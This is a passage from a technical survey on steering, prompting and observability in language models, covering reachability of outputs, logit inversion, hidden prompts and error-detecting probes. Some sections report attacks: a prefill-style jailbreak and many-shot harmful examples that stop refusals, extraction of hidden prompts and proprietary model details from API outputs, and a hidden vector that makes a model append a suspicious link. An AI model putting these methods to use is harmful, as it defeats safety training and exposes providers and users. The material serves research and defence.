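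*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that real activations have finite precision when it extends the theorem from hidden states to output probabilities. In 16-bit arithmetic, a vector of 2,304 numbers has about 10^11,097 possible values. Gemma-2-2B has more possible prompts than that at lengths above about 2,050 tokens, so some long prompts must share a vector, but this doesn't mean such a pair is likely to be found by chance.

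Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts from four datasets, about five billion pairs per model, and found no two that were equal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Part of this growth may reflect residual stream vectors getting longer. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn, and again found no equal vectors among more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also found none in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

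### Steered states that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) use the same method to compare steering with prompting in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They add a vector λv to the activations at every token position and ask whether any prompt gives the same activation without steering.

When a nonzero steering vector v is added at a single layer, all but finitely many strengths λ give a state that no prompt produces, whatever the weights and the direction of v. The steered state at that layer is x + λv, where x is the unsteered state for the same text. It equals another prompt's state x′ only if λv = x′ − x. For a given x and x′, at most one λ satisfies this equation, and there are finitely many pairs of states.

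Mishra and colleagues prove three theorems about particular kinds of vector. The first shows that if weights and steering vectors are drawn at random from distributions with a density, the probability that any prompt produces the same internal state as steering is zero. They argue that this extends to trained models because the distribution of the weights still has a density after gradient descent.

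In practice, researchers calculate steering vectors from the model itself, so v is not random once the weights are fixed. The second theorem covers the usual difference-of-means vectors. These are averages of analytic functions of the weights, so they are analytic too. The squared distance between the steered state and the other prompt's state is therefore also analytic in the weights, and the proof again needs only one choice of weights that makes this distance nonzero.

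For states at two different positions i and k, Mishra and colleagues set all weights and token embeddings to zero and give the two positions independent vectors P_i and P_k, so the network outputs only position vectors. A match would require every prompt in one set to have length k and every prompt in the other to have length i, which their assumptions exclude.

They also assume that within each set, no position holds the same token in all prompts. Taken literally, this rules out chat models, whose prompts all begin and end with the same formatting tokens. The gap doesn't look serious, because a final token shared by every prompt in both sets cancels out of the difference, and the counting argument above does not need the assumption.

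Let v* be the difference between the two states at one position, so that adding it makes them equal there. The third theorem shows that if the same vector is added at the next position, the states there will almost surely differ. This limit applies only to a fixed vector, since unrestricted additions can produce any state.

### Experiments on matching

Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusals and one that produces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

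Their first experiment uses SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from the activations at all its positions. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then repeats this at each later position. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, with distances near zero between the correct tokens' activations and the recorded ones. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, and even the closest token's activation clearly differed from the steered one.

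The failure at the first position is unsurprising, since each token in the vocabulary has only one unsteered state there. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, even when steering was strong, and running the model on that text gave unsteered answers. The steering vectors therefore did not move the activations towards those of another prompt of the same length.

A second experiment used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The distance did not shrink in the other models either.

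These distances cannot show whether the examples moved the activations in the steering direction. Suppose the steering vector is (3, 0) and the examples change the state by (3, 4). The examples have moved the state the full length of the vector, but its distance to the steered state has risen from 3 to 4. Comparing the components along the steering vector would distinguish this case from one where the examples work in an unrelated way.

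Other attempts failed too. In one, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was asked to copy a steered answer and did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. So a model can produce the same text while in different internal states.

### How close prompts can come

Exact equality is a strict standard. By the counting argument, a steering vector of length 0.000001 will almost always produce states that no prompt matches, although it would hardly ever change a word of the output. The theorems apply equally to such a vector and to one that changes the model's personality. The experiments need a looser standard because running prompts in batches changes the activations slightly. Mishra and colleagues count a token as a match if its distance is about ten times smaller than the next-closest token's. They leave open how close prompts can come to steered states and when rounding could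 produce exact matches.

Two other papers suggest that prompts and steering can resemble each other more than the theorems imply, but both fit the steering to the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares the two at a single attention head. It proves that the difference between their outputs is at most proportional to the distance from the head's query to the nearest query at which the outputs are equal, and never exceeds the largest distance between the value vectors involved. These bounds apply to one head, and errors in a full model can build up over heads and layers.

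*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats the effect of a prompt as a steering vector that varies from token to token, and trains simple models to reproduce it. Common steering methods imitated prompts poorly. Letting the steering strength vary between tokens helped, but a single direction with varying strength was not enough for complex instructions. Neither paper shows that a prompt can approximate an arbitrary steering vector, which matters to someone who has steered a model and wants to know whether its users could get the same effect with a prompt.

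Mishra and colleagues rightly conclude that success with steering does not prove that a model is vulnerable to prompts, but the absence of an exact match doesn't show that the model is safe from them either. Their text-only attack, which fixes the first word of the answer, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not refuse from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% for steering. In a version of the model with special safety training, the text attack never worked, while steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time. The theorems treat both models alike, even though text and steering led to similar outputs in the first and very different ones in the second.

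### Reaching outputs instead of states

A prompt can produce a chosen output without producing a chosen state, because many states give the same output. Under greedy decoding, the model normally picks the same token for every state in an open region of the state space, so a prompt only has to produce some state in that region to get that token.

For some tokens the region may be empty. For example, if the final vector is a single number z and three tokens have the logits −z, 0 and z, the second logit is never strictly the largest, whatever prompt or steering vector is used. In general, this happens when a token's row in the unembedding matrix is a weighted average of the other rows, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

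*What's the Magic Word?* defines a version of output controllability that one can measure, called k-ε controllability. Given a dataset of starting texts x_0 and target outputs y, a model is k-ε controllable if

Pr(y is not reachable from x_0 with a prompt of at most k tokens) ≤ ε

For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens reach 97% of the targets, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

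The 2023 experiments used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. Each prompt was placed before a Wikipedia excerpt to make the model output a single target token (a word or word fragment). With prompts of up to ten tokens, the token that actually came next in the excerpt was reachable in over 97% of 5,000 cases. Many of these targets were presumably easy, since the models were trained to predict the next token. The 75 tokens to which each model gave the highest probability were reachable at least 85% of the time.

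Prompts could reach only 46% of targets drawn uniformly from Falcon-7b's whole vocabulary. Among the reachable targets, unlikely tokens did not need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones, and prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low initial probability is therefore poor evidence that prompts cannot reach a token.

All these figures are lower bounds, because failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10^48 ten-token prompts, far more than the 65,536 possible targets.

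With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one continuation, so any limit on prompt length makes most sufficiently long outputs unreachable. For example, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of all possible eleven-token outputs. Most of the unreachable outputs are gibberish, so this result matters less than it may seem.

### Restricting the targets to meaningful text

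Soatto and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only meaningful sentences. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that a classifier based on human judgement treats as equivalent. The model then only has to produce a sentence from the class instead of one exact text.

"Taming AI Bots" concludes that, under its assumptions, a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a tiny probability. Random sampling gives every token some chance, but a 20-token sentence in which each token has a probability of 0.1 has a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. The paper also concludes that chatbots are controllable within the space of meanings under a stricter definition, which requires the model to reach the chosen meaning with near-certainty.

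This conclusion by Soatto and colleagues depends on their assumptions about well-trained models and applies only to meaningful prompts. They acknowledge that one cannot predict the reachable set for a model that receives gibberish. *What's the Magic Word?* criticises the restriction for this reason and allows any tokens in its own prompts. The objection is strong for security, because an attacker has no reason to write meaningful text.

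### Estimating controllable sets from samples

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates what users can control without looking inside the model. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes four time axes for a generative model: tokens, layers, generation steps and exchanges with the outside world. *GenCtrl* uses the last axis, so one step is one turn of a dialogue. The output is a measurement of the model's answer, such as a formality score between 0 and 1.

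Since prompts are countable, the reachable scores are countable too. Cheng and colleagues therefore count a score as reached if some answer comes within a tolerance γ of it. They divide the range into N intervals and ignore those that randomly chosen inputs hit with a probability below p. The number of samples they need from one starting text is at least N and at least

m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

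where δ is the allowed probability of missing an interval. The formula follows from a simple bound. The chance that m samples all miss an interval with probability p is (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of the N intervals is at most N(1 − p)^m. With ten intervals, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, 180 samples are enough.

The method extends from reachability to controllability by repeating this for many starting texts. The α-controllable set contains the intervals reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting texts. Cheng and colleagues estimate it by keeping only the intervals they reached from every sampled starting text. With α = 0.1 and a 5% allowance for each of the two kinds of error in their theorem, this takes 57 starting texts. At 180 samples each, that makes 10,260 dialogues. The overall confidence is about 90%.

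The theorem limits how much the estimate wrongly includes. The estimate can still leave out members of the α-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues say it leaves nothing out. In their own example, each of four sentence lengths is reachable from exactly three of four starting texts. All four lengths belong to the α-controllable set for α = 0.25, but none is reachable from all four texts, so the estimate from these texts would be empty. A score's presence in the estimated set is therefore better evidence than its absence.

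In the main experiment, the researchers asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a given formality. After each turn, they told the model whether its story was too formal or too informal. None was fully controllable after five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

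A model may be able to produce every score in the range but still not reliably produce the one a user requests. In tests of Qwen models without examples, coverage of the range increased with model size up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

Results also varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was very good at producing texts of a given length. Image generators struggled to draw a requested number of objects, and the best one was typically off by 3.5 when asked for up to 20. They were even worse at placing an object in a chosen part of the picture.

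The guarantees apply only to the inputs, starting texts and measurement that the researchers choose. For the formality task, the opening requests differed only in the score they asked for. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that other prompts could produce very formal and very informal stories, so the gaps in coverage reflect the requests tested rather than a limit on the scores the model can reach. The same caution applies to safety. If one prompt in a million makes a model produce something harmful, a tester needs about three million random samples for a 95% chance of finding such a prompt, while an attacker who searches deliberately may need far fewer.

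## What outputs reveal about internal states

An observer outside a language model may see all its logits, a few of its largest probabilities or only its text. The logits usually determine the final normalised vector exactly, while a single token reveals almost nothing about it.

### From logits to the final vector

The logits equal Uz, where U is the unembedding matrix and z is the final vector after normalisation, including the learned scale factors. Qwen3-8B-Base has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its logits give about 152,000 linear equations in the 4,096 entries of z. If U has rank 4,096, z is the only solution.

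Probabilities carry slightly less information, because softmax gives the same result if every logit rises by the same amount. This shift cancels out of differences:

log p_i − log p_j = (u_i − u_j) · z

where u_i is the row of U for token i. The probabilities of d + 1 tokens therefore give d equations, which is enough if the differences between the rows are linearly independent. Suppose that d is 2 and three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The vector z = (1.4, 0.2) then gives probabilities of 64.6%, 19.5% and 15.9%. The logarithms of the first two, minus that of the third, are 1.4 and 0.2 again. With the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) this would fail, because the first coordinate of z raises all three logits equally.

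*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to compress a model's outputs. The method takes d + 100 random tokens, because some tokens have nearly dependent rows. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) tests the inversion on four open-weight models. Normalisation puts vectors on a sphere, so the test undoes the learned factors and then measures how close the recovered vectors are to that sphere. A model's own outputs always came closest to its sphere, by several orders of magnitude.

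Without U, an observer can recover z only up to an unknown linear map. This is enough to tell whether two prompts give the same z, but not to read its coordinates. The observer can also learn the model's width by collecting outputs for many prompts and finding where their rank stops growing. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate a width of 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model with secret weights.

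Even with U, the observer learns z and not the final residual vector, whose length normalisation removes.

### Top probabilities, rankings and single tokens

Many providers return only the largest probabilities. The top 20 give 19 linear equations for z and one nonlinear equation, which comes from the total probability of all the other tokens. The observer also knows that every other token has a smaller logit. These inequalities narrow the set of possible values of z but don't reduce the set's dimension, so z can still vary in more than 4,000 dimensions in Qwen3-8B-Base.

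Some providers also let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of a chosen token. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use this option to recover all the probabilities even if the model returns only its top token. For each token, the observer searches for the smallest bias that makes it the top choice. This bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the largest one. Like the input in the earlier x² example, the bias lets the observer distinguish states that would otherwise give the same output.

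The method requires running the same prompt many times. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting one full set of probabilities takes 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a provider that returns five probabilities at a time. An observer who has already mapped the 4,096-dimensional space containing the logits needs only about 800 queries.

A complete ranking of the tokens, even without probabilities, also reveals a lot about z. In the three-token example, where z lies on a circle, the top token alone narrows z down to three eighths of the circle, and the whole ranking narrows it down to one eighth. With a large vocabulary, a ranking narrows z down much further. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) uses rankings to identify models and finds that any change to the weights completely changes this signature.

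A single sampled token doesn't rule out any z, because sampling gives every token a nonzero probability unless the software discards unlikely ones. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) compares the capacities of tokens and vectors. A token from a vocabulary of size V carries at most log₂ V bits, which is about 17 for Qwen3-8B-Base. A vector with n usable coordinates, each with B distinguishable values, can carry n log₂ B bits. This is 65,536 bits if all 4,096 coordinates use their full 16 bits, or 400 bits if only 100 coordinates are usable at four bits each.

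Sampling the same prompt repeatedly reveals the output probabilities, but slowly. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million samples.

How well a hidden prompt can be recovered depends on which of the model's outputs are available. Morris and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct prompts from the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B's chat version. It recovered 23% of them exactly, but did poorly unless it received almost all the probabilities. A similar network that received only generated text recovered none.

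Text reveals more than that last result suggests. Nazir and colleagues report that a later text-based method recovered exactly 21% of the prompts in the same collection word for word.

Their own method uses the probabilities at several successive tokens, and its success rate rose from 24% with one token to 51% with 64. More readings help here for the same reason they help in Kalman's observability test, where each reading adds rows to the observability matrix.

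### What earlier layers would require

To recover the last position's vector at an earlier layer from z, an observer needs the weights, the final vector's missing length, and the keys and values from all earlier positions. With those keys and values fixed, the later layers must also be injective. Even then, recovery can magnify small errors. If the later layers shrink a direction by a factor of 1,000, an error of 0.004 in the final vector becomes an error of 4 in the earlier one.

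Without the keys and values, the next-token logits for a 1,000-token prompt in Qwen3-8B-Base give only 4,095 equations for the 4.1 million unknowns at one layer. Some software returns logits at every position of the prompt, which gives only one fewer equation than unknowns for each position.

Later tokens also carry information about earlier positions, because they attend to those positions. The model stores 73,728 numbers per token in its key–value cache, or about 74 million for this prompt. Each generated token provides 4,095 equations, so determining an arbitrary cache of this size would take the full logits for at least 18,000 tokens. The real number could be much higher, because successive logits may partly repeat each other. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds that logits over sequences of tokens have a low-rank structure of their own.

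These counts assume that the cache can contain any numbers. If the cache came from an ordinary prompt, the observer can search for a prompt that reproduces the logits, since different prompts almost never produce the same final vector. Running the model on that prompt then gives every activation. This fails if someone has steered the model, because steered activations generally don't match those produced by any prompt.

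### When the visible text is the state

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of recovering activations by taking the last c tokens as the state. They prove that an observer who has seen the model generate t tokens knows the last t tokens of the state, and knows the whole state once t reaches c. This follows from the shift register, since c new tokens push out everything previously in the window.

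Reconstructibility, called constructibility in linear theory, is the ability to determine a model's present state from its outputs, whereas observability concerns its starting state. For example, if a model always writes "yes", then after c steps, where c is the length of the context window, an observer knows that the window contains only that word but has learned nothing about the original prompt. Liu and colleagues describe current transformer language models as observable, but this follows from their results only if the observer can also see the starting text, which leaves nothing to infer.

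The theorem holds for every deterministic network, so it gives no information about the activations of a particular one. Recovering the context yields the activations only if the observer also has the weights. Someone who has read a whole conversation with a closed model knows its state in the sense of knowing the context, but doesn't know any of its activations.

Reconstructibility can fail if the model feeds a continuous vector back into its window instead of a token. Liu and colleagues prove that some networks of this kind are neither observable nor reconstructible. They do this by keeping the state inside a region where the visible output never changes. For example, suppose a hidden number starts between −1 and 1 and halves at every step. If the model writes "yes" whenever the number is in that range, it always writes "yes", so the number can't be determined from the text.

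This proves only that such networks exist, and trained models may not behave this way. However, some systems do put continuous vectors in the context. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* replaces the text an AI agent receives from its tools with compact vectors, so a transcript of the agent's words would omit part of its state.

### Hidden prompts

System prompts that a provider hides from the user also make part of the state invisible. Liu and colleagues tested how much the output text reveals about a hidden element placed before the user's prompt. They used sentences from film reviews as user prompts, decoded greedily, and compared up to 100 tokens of output across different hidden elements. The table gives the size of the largest group of hidden elements that produced identical text.

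| Hidden element | What the observer does not know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed token | Which of 100 tokens it is | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed vector | Which average of ten random token embeddings it is | 70% | 15% |
| A vector updated at every step from the m likeliest next tokens | The number m, from 1 to 20 | 80% | 30% |

These figures describe the worst case, so other hidden choices may be easier to identify. They also depend on the observer seeing only greedily decoded text. Different hidden tokens almost always lead to different probabilities, so someone with the weights and the full logits could in principle tell the tokens apart after a single step. Greedy decoding discards most of this information because it outputs only the top token.

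A well-chosen user prompt makes hidden tokens easier to identify from a model's outputs. Liu and colleagues optimised a prompt to make GPT-2's outputs differ as much as possible across 1,000 possible hidden tokens. With this prompt, the largest group of indistinguishable tokens made up 1% of the total, far less than with handwritten prompts such as "Print the first token:". However, the optimised prompt consists of continuous vectors, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot enter.

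Two states that produce the same output over a limited number of tokens aren't necessarily indistinguishable, because they may still produce different outputs later. Liu and colleagues built such cases by optimising a hidden vector. When they asked LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous, the altered model first gave the same explanation as the normal model, word for word, then directed the reader to a suspicious link. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards.

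### Probing for errors that confidence misses

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, uses "observability" in a different sense, to mean how well a linear probe on a middle layer's activations predicts a model's errors beyond what the model's confidence already predicts. The paper measures error as the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

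Carmichael first fits a regression that predicts the loss from the highest next-token probability and the length of the residual vector. The probe then learns to predict whether the actual loss is above or below that prediction. Its score is the rank correlation between its output and the loss, after controlling for the same two quantities. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values.

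In GPT-2, these controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed 60% of the correlation on average. Much of what a probe seems to learn about errors is therefore already available from the model's confidence.

A stricter score also controls for the predictions of a small neural network that reads the final layer. The table shows both scores for some of the models.

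| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

The best evidence that architecture matters comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data with similar settings. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.10, while six with other shapes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. But no other Pythia model in the study has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show whether the number of layers, the number of heads, both, or neither is responsible.

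The paper's title also overstates the role of architecture. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but their scores are very different. Pythia-1.4B scored 0.314 early in training, then lost most of that score even as its language modelling improved. Carmichael acknowledges that the training method affects which architectures lose the signal.

A high score here suggests that the middle layers contain information about errors that the outputs don't readily show, which is almost the opposite of observability in control theory. This doesn't prove that the information is unobservable, because a better predictor might find it in the final layer or in the full logits. The information can still be useful for monitoring. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence-based monitoring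 missed.

### Steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, study whether a steering vector's effect on the outputs identifies the vector. Let J be the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits. If J v₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so to first order, v and v + v₀ change the logits in the same way. All vectors v₀ with this property together form the unobservable subspace of the linearised model when the observer sees only the logits. If this subspace contains more than zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect.

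The result is correct, but the subspace may be very small. The logits may respond to every direction except the one that the final normalisation hides. The hidden direction at the steered layer also varies with the prompt, so a fixed v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the subspace is large, but they estimate its size from the covariance of activations instead of from J. Over 200 prompts, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. However, 200 activation vectors can't vary along more than 200 directions in any model. Low variance along a direction also doesn't show that the direction has no effect on the logits.

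In one study's main experiment, researchers added random vectors at right angles to a steering vector, then used classifiers to score the generated text for five traits, including formality and politeness. On average, the scores changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, a change conventionally considered negligible.

When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering had. To first order, a vector in the unobservable subspace would not have moved them. The experiment therefore shows that the classifiers fail to detect many changes, which is a good reason not to identify a steering vector from its effect on a trait score. It doesn't show that the vectors can't be told apart using the logits.

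When an observer sees only a few logits, there is certain to be a large unobservable subspace. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) consider adding the same vector to a model's activations for k multiple-choice questions with q possible answers each, which gives qk answer logits. If the Jacobian of these logits with respect to the added vector has rank qk, the vectors that produce the same logits form a smooth, possibly curved set of dimension d − qk, where d is the model's width. This holds exactly, not just to first order. In Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584, 40 questions with four answers each leave 3,424 dimensions undetermined.

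### Reading the activations directly

A researcher who runs the model can record the activations instead of inferring them from outputs. The sensor matrix C is then the identity for the recorded state, so that state is observable whatever the weights are.

Recording only part of the state gives a smaller C. A monitor that stores one layer's vector at the last position can't necessarily recover the vectors at other positions or earlier layers. Recording every layer's residual vectors for a 1,000-token prompt in Qwen3-8B-Base takes about 300 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A researcher can instead keep the text and any steering vectors and rerun the model when needed, although rounding may cause slight differences.

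Reading the activations resolves only part of the ambiguity that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe. The vectors v and v + v₀ may have the same effect on the logits, but anyone who reads the steered layer can see which one was added. They still can't tell from the activations which vector, if either, represents formality.

Such a researcher can observe the internal states, so the open question is how to interpret them. The researcher has to choose a target for the probe, such as the token loss in Carmichael's study, and check that the labels measure what they are supposed to. To test whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads, the researcher has to change the activations along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.
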